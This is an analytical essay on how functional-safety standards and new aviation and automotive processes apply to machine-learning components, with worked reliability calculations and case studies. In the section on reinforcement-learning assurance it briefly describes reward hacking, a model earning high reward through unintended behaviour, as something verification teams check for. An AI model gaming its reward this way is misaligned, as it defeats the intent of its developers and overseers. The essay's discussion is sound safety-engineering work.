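Readers disagree about how much this covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes it as advice against any AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. It finds the derived standards for railways, machinery and the process industry equally rigid. It also counts DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high integrity levels, but the obstacles Dmitriev and colleagues found in DO-178C were objectives that a neural network cannot meet.

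*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links the entry to systems that reconfigure themselves while running, which the same table also discourages. A frozen model does not reconfigure itself, but the paper still concludes that statistical learning cannot directly meet the standards, partly because they do not allow safety requirements that software meets only with some probability.

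Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry most narrowly. They think it concerns AI that responds to faults in a control system, which would make the system unpredictable, and so does not apply to a network that performs the control function itself. The standard's explanatory text supports them. It describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults, and adds that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications", which fits a program built from explicit rules much better than a network trained on pictures.

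If the narrow reading is right, the maker still has to show that the network is safe enough. Braband and Schäbe suggest counting its errors against the allowance for random hardware failures. At SIL 2, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. A detector that examines ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every missed person counted as a dangerous failure, it could miss only one in 36 billion images, even if hardware failures used none of the allowance. A real system could tolerate more misses, because the next image or another sensor may reveal the person, but the maker would have to prove how often that happens.

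*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German research project ExamAI, argues that the tables probably cannot be repaired, because rules that select safety measures by integrity level can hardly work for machine learning. It argues that makers should instead justify their measures case by case.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text reports that the entry is under review for a future edition of IEC 61508. The second part of the third edition, on whole systems, reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Railway engineers are revising a similar entry. Their planned amendment, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would explain that the table mainly concerns safety-related functions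 and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. It would also give examples of AI in areas that don't affect safety. Deleting such entries would not solve the main problem. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* notes that ISO 26262 does not mention AI, yet many of its techniques still do not fit a neural network.

### Whether AI is really different

Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that engineers blame AI for difficulties that any automated car would have. In their example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. If the engineers never specified that hidden areas may contain people, the car may drive past too fast to stop, whether they wrote its software or trained it. They have to correct the description of the street first and then, if the software is learned, ask for training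 pictures with labelled hidden areas.

Salay and colleagues had already accepted much of this in 2017, when they suggested that recognising pedestrians may be impossible to specify in principle, because people understand such categories partly through examples. On that view, developers turned to machine learning because they had no specification, and a hand-written pedestrian detector would have lacked one too.

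But some conventional perception software did have a usable specification, because its makers had chosen a sensor and a task that allowed one. Gariel and colleagues compare a camera with a radar, whose makers can model every step of a detection from known physics. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, standards for industrial machinery take another approach and define the detection of a person through measurable functions, for instance that a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance.

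The objection is weakest where the component's internals matter. Suppose a hand-written detector ignores anything shorter than 1.2 metres. A reviewer can find that rule, realise that it excludes small children, and have it changed while leaving the other rules alone. By Salay and Czarnecki's scores, about half of the standard's verification methods still apply to such a program, which has readable code but no specification, compared with at most a quarter for a neural network without a specification. Nolte and colleagues themselves list the opacity of networks, their sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the adequacy of data sets as problems specific to AI.

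Nolte and colleagues were replying partly to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who had said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". Open streets had already caused problems at the top of the V, where engineers describe what the car must do. Learned components add problems at the bottom, where reviewers used to compare the code with its design. The group wants makers to analyse the car's behaviour first and derive the requirements for its learned components from that analysis. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, assumes that makers have already done the analysis for the whole car, but the group says it gives no specific method for connecting the results to the requirements for a model.

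## New lifecycles for learned components in aircraft and cars

Engineers can write requirements for which pictures to collect for a pedestrian detector, how to train the model and how many errors to accept before release, even though nobody can compare the model's weights with a written requirement. The new processes for aircraft and cars therefore add steps for data, training and measured performance to the old lifecycle and leave most of it unchanged.

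### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA calls the new steps learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes the definition. In plain terms, learning assurance is the planned work that gives enough confidence that the maker has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the model performs as required on new inputs.

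EASA's concept paper of March 2024 shows the development process as a W. The maker works down from the requirements for the whole system to the data and the training, then up to tests of the trained model. It then works down again to put the model on the aircraft's computer, and up through tests of the component and the system. The W has a middle peak because engineers train the model on powerful machines on the ground and then convert it into a version that runs on board, and each version needs its own tests.

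EASA attaches numbered objectives to every step and suggests ways to meet many of them. It does not accept models that keep learning in service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, EASA will also at first accept only learned components below the two highest software levels, A and B.

### The draft aviation standard, step by step

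SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an industry standard for the same purpose, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, places the standard between the existing ones for whole aircraft systems and those for single items of software and hardware, and DO-178C stays unchanged.

The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Its constituent consists of a program that prepares the images, a neural network that looks for the sign in each one, and a simple rule for determining whether enough images showed it. The steps below follow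 Bezzecchi and colleagues' outline of the draft, with details from EASA's concept paper, which uses the same W and much of the same vocabulary.

The work starts with the constituent's requirements and its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it must work. For the sign detector, these would include the aircraft's speed, the distance to the sign, the light, the weather and the blur from a vibrating camera. The maker may choose a narrower domain for the model than for the system around it, for instance by leaving out heavy snow, but must then write requirements for detecting inputs that fall outside it. Specialists then check whether the list of conditions and their ranges is complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises EASA for making these definitions central but giving developers no further guidance on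 how to write them.

Next, the maker specifies where the data should come from, how accurate they must be, how people should label them and how well they must represent the domain. One way to check whether the data are complete is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five conditions with ten ranges each make 100,000 boxes, and a photograph of an airport varies in far more than five ways. EASA concedes that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image. A European research project, MLEAP, concluded that judging completeness usually takes a lot of case-by-case work by experts.

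The maker divides the data into three sets. Engineers fit the model to the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. Read literally, that rule would let a maker put two images taken a tenth of a second apart into different sets, so a reviewer should ask whether the sets come from different approaches to different signs.

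Before training, the maker writes down the type of model, the training algorithm, the performance measures and the acceptable level for each measure. EASA lets the maker choose these levels. During training, the maker records how the errors fall and shows that the process is reproducible. Engineers may repeat this cycle many times until the model does well enough on the validation set.

Verification then has to show that the model will also do well on new images. EASA requires a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the error rate in service could be than the error rate in training. One classic formula from statistics sets the limit at

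√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If d is one million, a maker with 100 million examples could promise only that the error rate will rise by less than 23 percentage points. EASA admits that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and lets makers derive one from a large test set instead.

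The maker also tests how the model responds to sensor noise, fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to fool it. EASA expects the tests to cover every pair of conditions in the domain, such as low sun with a wet runway. Five conditions, each divided into ten ranges, give 1,000 such pairs, compared with 100,000 full combinations. Covering pairs partly replaces structural coverage and has a similar weakness, because a model that fails only when three conditions coincide can pass. If the model does badly and the engineers revise it, they may have to collect a new test set, since the old one has influenced the design.

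In the last step, engineers freeze the model, remove the parts used only for training, and convert it for the aircraft's hardware, perhaps with less precise arithmetic. Conventional software standards apply from this point, but they are not sufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that nobody can tell from a single piece of software whether the converted model still behaves like the trained one, so the manufacturer has to compare the two after the parts are integrated. EASA suggests running the same test set on both. It also notes that there is still no suitable guidance for graphics processors, on which many networks run.

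The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning), and only up to software level C. If the hazard assessment puts a function at level B or A, the maker cannot use the standard for it. Both limits make the steps above workable, because a model that changed in flight would no longer be the one that passed the tests. The first issue will also exclude information security and human factors.

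In August 2025 the committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but it is still a draft. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026, with use cases and other supporting documents to follow in June 2027. EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to answer the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, in June, EASA released a third concept paper for comment, which extends its technical guidance to models that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

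### Cars that cause harm without a fault

A car can injure someone even when every part works as designed. For example, a low sun may dazzle the camera, so that the software does not detect a pedestrian and the car does not brake. ISO 26262 leaves out such cases, as Salay and colleagues had pointed out. ISO covered them in a separate document, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It issued this document as a publicly available specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

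Under ISO 21448, the maker looks for insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or situations where the function does not perform well enough. The maker then looks for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Foreseeable misuse also counts, such as a driver reading messages because the car usually steers itself. The standard covers more than AI, since a hand-written program or a weak radar can also be insufficient.

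ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Known hazardous scenarios are easier to address because the maker can add a sensor, improve the detector, restrict the function to certain roads or warn the driver earlier, and then test the result in those same scenarios. The maker has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long drives on public roads or large numbers of varied simulations, and may not find them before customers encounter them.

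Such a search has no natural end, so the maker has to decide in advance how much is enough. It sets an acceptance criterion, which states the risk it considers tolerable, and uses this to set a validation target, which is the amount of testing the system must complete with acceptable results. Suppose, for illustration, that a maker accepts at most one rear-end collision caused by needless emergency braking in 100 million hours, and estimates that one in 100 needless brakings leads to a collision. The car may then brake needlessly at most once in a million hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the testers need about 3 million hours without a single needless braking. In practice, the maker has to justify its own figures for the tolerable collision rate and the share of needless brakings that lead to a collision.

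### ISO/PAS 8800 and the data behind a model

The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle starts once the analysis of the whole car has produced safety requirements for its AI. The maker refines these into requirements that a model can meet, describes the inputs the model will receive, and chooses a type of model and an architecture. It then prepares the datasets, trains and tests the model, and analyses what could still go wrong. It repeats this cycle as often as needed, depending on the results. After release, the maker monitors the model's performance on the road, because streets and traffic change, and returns to the earlier steps if it finds a problem.

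The clauses on data treat a dataset almost as a product with its own lifecycle. The maker analyses how faults in the data could make the car unsafe, writes requirements for the dataset, designs and collects it, and maintains it afterwards. Someone verifies that the data meet the requirements. Someone also validates that the dataset suits its purpose, which is harder. For a pedestrian detector, a reviewer could verify that the set contains 5,000 correctly labelled pictures of wheelchair users, but might find during validation that all of them were taken in sunshine.

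To claim conformity, the maker has to produce specified documents, called work products. Those for the data record such things as the requirements for each dataset and the results of the checks. An assurance argument then connects the evidence to the claim that the remaining risk from the AI is acceptable. If the detector finds 98 percent of pedestrians in the test set, for example, the maker has to explain in the argument why the test pictures resemble the streets where the car will drive, and why 98 percent is good enough.

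### From a system target to a model target

That last explanation requires some mathematics, which the new documents largely leave to the maker. As Pai points out, EASA's guidance does not explain how to get from a permitted failure probability for a system to a permitted error rate for a model. Nolte and colleagues found the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800.

Suppose a car's detector misses 5 percent of frames in which a person is visible, and the car fails to brake after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing three given frames is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. But misses tend to cluster in neighbouring frames. The table assumes that every miss changes the chance of missing the next frame by the same amount.

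| Chance of missing the next frame after a miss | Chance of missing three given frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.000125 |
| 50% | 0.0125 |
| 90% | 0.0405 |
| 100% | 0.05 |

The detector has the same 5 percent error rate in every row, yet the car's failure rate differs by a factor of 400. The permitted error rate varies even more when an engineer starts from the safety target. If the car may miss all three given frames at most once in 10,000 times, the detector could miss 4.6 percent of individual frames if its misses are independent, but only 0.01 percent if they always occur together.

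A longer encounter also has more places where three misses in a row could occur. In 12 frames, such a run could start at any of ten frames. Even if misses are independent, the chance of at least one run is about 0.0012, nearly ten times the chance of missing three given frames in a row.

Pai works through the calculation for the airport sign detector. Pilots watch for the signs themselves, so the system is an extra layer of protection and its failure counts as "minor", with a limit of one failure in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment divides this allowance among the system's parts. The share for missed signs is 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

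The detector has a little over a second to confirm a sign. At 30 knots the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. The detector must first pick up the sign from 85 metres away, and a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector examines 12 images in the time between. The system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, in any order, and fails if the detector misses it in seven or more.

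If each image has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of failure is the sum, for every number i of misses from 7 to 12, of

(number of ways to choose i images out of 12) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Setting this equal to 2 in 10,000 gives a p of about 12.4 percent. To leave a margin, Pai requires the detector to miss at most 10 percent of images, which lowers the calculated chance of failure to about 0.5 in 10,000. The maker can then require the model to find the sign in at least 90 percent of test images, which a tester can check.

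An earlier assessment of the same system, by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), used an approximation and allowed a miss rate of 19 percent with a threshold of five detections. By Pai's formula, that combination would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice the allowed rate.

To check the 10 percent, the tester needs enough images to be confident of the measured rate. Pai uses a formula that holds for any distribution of inputs:

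number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the accepted error in the measured rate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. If ε is 1.2 percentage points (half the margin between 10 and 12.4 percent) and δ is one in 1,000, the tester needs 26,393 independent images. Twelve frames from one approach are not independent, so they do not count as 12 images.

Pai acknowledges that real frames are correlated, and defends the independence assumption as a way to set requirements, not to verify them. This is reasonable only if the maker then verifies the requirements without that assumption. A detector that misses every frame in 10 percent of approaches and none in the rest would pass the requirement for single images, but the system would fail 500 times as often as allowed. Pai therefore requires tests of the whole constituent on correlated sequences.

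Such tests are feasible here. By the formula for failure-free testing, about 15,000 independent, representative approaches without a missed sign would demonstrate the target with 95 percent confidence, however correlated the frames are. The same direct test would be infeasible for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms. Lowering the threshold from six detections would reduce missed signs but could stop more aircraft for signs that aren't there.

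Assigning a failure probability to a neural network breaks with aviation practice, because RTCA has always refused to assign one to software. The committee's slides on the new standard seem inconsistent on this point. One slide describes a deployed model as software, which is either correct or incorrect. The same slide also describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors, and Pai's method is compatible only with this second view.

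### Fixed limits and limits the maker chooses

Both sectors set firm outcome requirements at some levels and leave the maker to choose and justify a figure at others.

| Subject | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the system | Fixed limits by severity, such as one in 1,000 flight hours for a minor failure | Fixed limits for random hardware failures only |
| Harm without a fault | Part of the same safety assessment | The maker sets an acceptance criterion and justifies it |
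| Error rate of the model | The maker sets and documents it | The maker derives it from the car's safety requirements |
| Performance on new inputs | EASA requires a numerical bound but sets no value | The maker argues that its evidence is sufficient |
| Data | The maker writes quality requirements; the test set must be separate | The maker writes requirements and checks the data against them |

An aircraft maker has less freedom than a car maker, because the error rate it chooses has to keep within a limit fixed by the regulator, while a car maker chooses both the tolerable risk and how to achieve it. Two car makers could both follow ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 and release detectors with very different error rates, each with a good argument. The quality of the assessor therefore matters more for cars.

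The FAA would like aviation to focus more on outcomes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that flies. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and demonstrate. These include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, how much small changes in input affect the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

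The agency has tried this approach on a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. The FAA has approved a method for showing that the network complies with the rules. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. Engineers can presumably still run that algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for any input, so the network has something close to a specification, which a sign detector lacks. The approval shows that a careful maker can get a neural network through the existing system, but it is a poor test of the harder problem of approving networks without such a specification.

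There is still no evidence that the new steps reduce failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues support the draft standard but cite no comparison between models developed with and without it, and Pai leaves a full validation of the method to future work. There is good reason to expect some of the steps to help. A separate test set reveals when a model has only memorised its training pictures, and a comparison on the target hardware can catch errors in converting the model. The benefit of a longer description of the domain or another report on data quality is much less clear.

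Accident records will not settle this soon, because the first approved functions are ones whose failure does little harm. Records of ordinary errors could settle it sooner. EASA already wants learned systems to record data in service so that makers can monitor their performance. A log of every sign that the pilot saw and the detector missed would show whether the 10 percent miss rate on the test set also held at the airport.

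## Limiting the learned component and arguing that the whole is safe

Under the new lifecycles for aircraft and cars, makers still lack a complete specification for a learned component. Engineers can work around that gap by surrounding a network with conventional software that catches its dangerous outputs. They can also argue, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe despite the gap.

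### Two networks and a monitor

Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) found that a frozen network could satisfy DO-178C at level D, but they regarded the traceability objectives of the higher levels as unachievable. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reach level C without meeting those objectives. The system searches images from a forward-facing camera for airport signs. The level D version only informs the pilots, while the level C version can also trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, for example when an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

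The level C version has two neural networks that do the same job. One finds and classifies signs in a single pass. The other first picks out regions that might contain a sign and then examines them. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators.

A conventional program, the monitor, compares the two answers, each of which consists of a type of sign and a box around it. If the types differ, or the boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Otherwise it passes on the first network's answer. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, which must give at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can therefore pass with slightly less than half of each in common.

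A mistake by a single network should now lead to an invalid output rather than a wrong one. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network therefore needs to meet only level D, although the whole system counts as level C. They checked 23 objectives that level C adds and that learned components might affect.

| How the case study deals with the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14 | Colleagues review the written requirements |
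| On the trained model only | 4 | Tests of the model stand in for tests of the code on the aircraft's computer |
| Through the architecture | 5 | The second network and the monitor stand in for trace links into the network |

The architecture gives the maker a reason to ask the authority to accept the system even though it does not meet the five objectives in the last row. The detailed analysis supports this reason for only four of the five: tracing the network's design to its requirements, identifying design features that no requirement called for, and two kinds of test coverage. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control. According to the same analysis, ordinary methods could satisfy it, but the case study did not apply them. EASA's guidance has no counterpart to the other four, so EASA evidently does not expect a network to meet them.

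Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. They did not derive it from the number of wrong answers that would get past the monitor, which is the figure a safety assessor would want.

### Whether two networks fail independently

Suppose each network overlooks 10 percent of signs. If the misses are independent, both networks overlook the same sign in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

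0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

which gives 5.5 percent for a correlation of 0.5, and the full 10 percent if the networks always miss the same signs. The monitor is no help in those cases, because two networks that both report no sign agree with each other.

Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the networks' boxes overlap, but not how often both networks are wrong together. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, which is a reason not to assume that the networks fail independently. Using different people, languages and simulators does remove some shared causes of failure, such as a bug in one training program or a batch of wrong labels.

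Other shared causes of failure remain. The requirements for both sets of images specify the same three airports, four kinds of weather and distances of 10 to 16 metres. If nobody thought to include faded signs, neither network has learned to read them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, warns that testing one model against another from the same data source will probably not reveal dangerous situations missing from that data. It also cites research in which combining different models did not always protect a system against inputs designed to fool it.

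Makers could measure joint failures by running both networks on the same labelled images, but they would need many images. Dmitriev and colleagues document a set of 552. Even if all of these were independent test images and the networks never missed the same sign, makers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that joint misses occur in fewer than about 1 in 184 images.

The distances also suggest that this work demonstrates an approval method more than a usable brake. By Pai's figures, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to stop, even before counting the pilot's reaction time, which is more than the greatest distance in the images.

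### Safety nets for collision avoidance

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger guarantee for a network that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The planned collision avoidance system ACAS X uses a precomputed table of the best advice for each combination of distance, direction, speed and other variables. Even a heavily thinned version of the table for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network trained on the table takes up far less space, but it gets some of the entries wrong.

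A "safety net" corrects those errors. Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the table and copy the entries it gets wrong into a second, smaller table. In flight, the program checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The combination agrees with the original table at every entry however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the second table bigger.

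Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, publicly available versions of the system.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Situations the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

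The guarantee holds only for situations in the table. Real aircraft fly at distances and angles between its entries. The safety net rounds these to the nearest entry, whereas the original systems interpolate. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by more than four degrees. An earlier version of the method proved agreement across whole regions between entries, but only for fixed speeds of both aircraft and one value of the time to closest approach.

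It is also unclear how much memory the method saves. Christensen and colleagues compare their results for simplified versions of the system with the 4 gigabytes needed for the much larger ACAS X table. A plain list of the best advice for each situation in the simplified versions, at one byte each, would take about 2 megabytes for horizontal advice and 35 for vertical, which is less than the safety nets take. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 megabytes, which would be a real saving. The full system has up to ten thousand times as many situations in each part, and nobody yet knows how large its safety net would be.

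Still, the method avoids the usual difficulty with learned components, because the complete table serves as a specification. Engineers can test the network against every entry, and they even want it to memorise its training data. A sign detector has no such table, so they cannot test it this way.

### Functions with no safe fallback

Without such a table, engineers can still use a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks a learned component's outputs in service and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The monitor needs a rule that a conventional program can check and a safe action to take when an output breaks that rule.

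*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes several robots for which engineers could write such rules. One robot is meant to grasp debris in space. Its 20 requirements include avoiding collisions and applying the right force, and its monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. In a simulated warehouse, another monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a person. Sensors can measure force and distance, so a monitor can check them without interpreting the whole scene.

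If a drone that inspects mines loses its signal, its fallback is to retrace its path and land. But GPS does not work underground, and on its way back the drone could hit a wall or, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion. The engineers therefore had to analyse the hazards of the fallback too and test it in a laboratory and a simulator.

For some functions, doing nothing is dangerous. If a monitor stops a collision avoidance system from giving doubtful advice, the two aircraft are still approaching each other. If a monitor rejects a car's camera data in the fast lane of a motorway, the car may cause a crash by braking or hit someone by driving on. Stopping a ventilator because its controller gave a strange command would leave the patient without air. In each case, the conventional part has to carry out at least a basic version of the task, although the maker would not need the network if that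 part could do the whole task well.

A monitor that checks only a pedestrian detector's output can't tell when the detector has missed someone, because an empty street is a normal output. The monitor needs independent information, for example from the kind of obstacle-detecting radar that Salay and Czarnecki suggested for cars that only have to avoid collisions.

### Sorting AI by its role

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also gives engineers a way to describe how much a system depends on AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sorts AI into six usage levels by its role.

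| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, where the function cannot make decisions automatically |
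| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The report also divides AI into three classes according to how far existing safety standards can be applied. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under those standards. In class II, they cannot do so fully, but they can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One component can have parts in different classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be in class I while the trained network is in class II or III.

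Existing standards suffice for class I at any usage level, and for classes II and III at level D, where the AI may even keep learning in service. At levels A to C, the maker has to assemble suitable extra requirements for class II, and the report offers no solution for class III.

This gives makers a strong reason to move AI out of the safety function. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a separate laser scanner cuts the motor's power if anyone comes too close. If the network often steers towards people, the scanner has to act more often, and each time there is a small chance that it will fail. The report's example of level C is a change in the demands on a safety system, so the maker would have to consider the network's driving, even though the network looks like level D because it cannot switch off the scanner.

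The scheme helps to organise a design review, but it does not settle whether a particular network belongs in class II or class III, which is the hardest question. The maker has to show that its extra methods are good enough. The document is only a technical report, so it cannot impose requirements.

ISO and the IEC are preparing a successor in three parts, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 has been a registered project since May 2024. According to the German standards body DIN, it will contain requirements on processes, methods and architectures, including conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Makers are to use it with the existing safety standards for their industry. Parts 2 and 3 will contain guidance and examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3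 closed on 11 April 2026. In June 2026 ISO listed all three parts at that stage, with at least one more vote to come before publication.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assessor who accepts a second network in place of trace links is accepting an argument. A safety case makes such an argument explicit by setting out, in structured form and with evidence, why a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In its basic form, the maker states a claim, gives evidence for it, and explains why the evidence supports the claim (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

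For Pai's detector of No Entry signs, for example, the maker claims that the system misses a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 approaches. The evidence is a log of 15,000 approaches without a miss. The maker then argues that the log is long enough, and that the approaches were independent and resemble those the system will meet in service.

A reviewer can accept the log and still reject the argument. If every recorded approach took place in daylight, the maker has to collect more evidence or restrict the claim to daylight. A complete safety case combines many such claims to support a claim about the whole system. Two common diagram styles show how the claims connect, but Chen and colleagues point out that they give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

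### UL 4600 and performance in service

In 2020, UL published UL 4600, a standard for products that work without human supervision, mainly driverless cars. It requires a safety case and lists the subjects the case must address, with examples and common mistakes, so that makers do not overlook hazards. The maker may leave out many of the listed items if it explains why they do not apply. An independent assessor then checks the safety case.

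UL 4600 does not prescribe sensors, a network design or a number of test miles. It also sets no maximum crash rate, so the maker has to decide what risk is acceptable and defend that decision. The standard suits a technology for which nobody knows the best design, but it makes the assessor's job hard, because they have to judge a long argument without fixed limits to compare it with.

Makers must also keep testing the argument after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. For example, a maker might claim that its car detects at least 999 of every 1,000 visible pedestrians before they are within 40 metres. If the cars on the road do worse, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The maker then has to correct the car or the argument.

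Such indicators give results much sooner than accident counts. About 3,000 independent encounters without a late detection would support this claim with 95 percent confidence, by the formula for failure-free testing. But a car cannot log a pedestrian it never detects, so its maker needs another way to find those misses, such as a second sensor or people who review the recordings.

A reading can worsen because the system has changed or because its surroundings have, and Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose treating the two cases separately. If a city fills with electric scooters, for instance, a car's software may be unchanged, but its original tests no longer represent the streets. In that case, they would have the maker seek approval again for the new conditions or revise the conditions of use. Because a faulty sensor could otherwise restrict a system permanently, they would also wait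 for confirmation before acting on a single bad reading, unless it broke an absolute safety rule. They have not yet tested the proposal on a real system.

### AMLAS and learning by trial and error

UL 4600 covers the whole product, while AMLAS, a method published by University of York researchers in 2021, focuses on the learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the six stages of AMLAS and adapts them to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

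The maker first describes the system and its surroundings and assigns safety requirements to the learned component. It then translates these into requirements that a model can meet, specifies and collects the data, and trains the model. A separate team verifies the model, and the maker then tests it inside the complete system. At each stage, the maker fills in a standard argument template with its own evidence. If the model fails a requirement, the maker goes back to an earlier stage.

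Reinforcement learning mainly changes the work on data, because the model generates its own experience as it acts, usually in a simulator. The maker writes plans for training and for its own tests in place of fixed datasets. The verification team writes another plan that the developers are not allowed to see. Both teams also look for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward by behaving in a way nobody wanted.

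Imrie and colleagues test this on a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 percent of trips. It may hit the obstacle in at most 10 percent of trips and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Trips | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 |
| Verification, random start | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 |
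| Verification, start near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 |

The vehicle seemed ready until the verification team started it close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it failed there and that the makers should revisit their plans. The separate test was useful, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. With 250 trips, chance alone could shift the measured success rate by about 6 percentage points either way, so neither the 57.6 percent result nor the results above 60 percent show whether the true rate is above or below 60. The limit of 20 steps also applies to every trip, and many trips could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.5.

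AMLAS leaves such decisions about evidence largely to the maker. It also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, so it would not by itself have caught a mistake like the one in Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS. Chen and colleagues add that the method requires much manual work and focuses on development, offering little help with models that keep learning in service.

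### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. In the years before the accident, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

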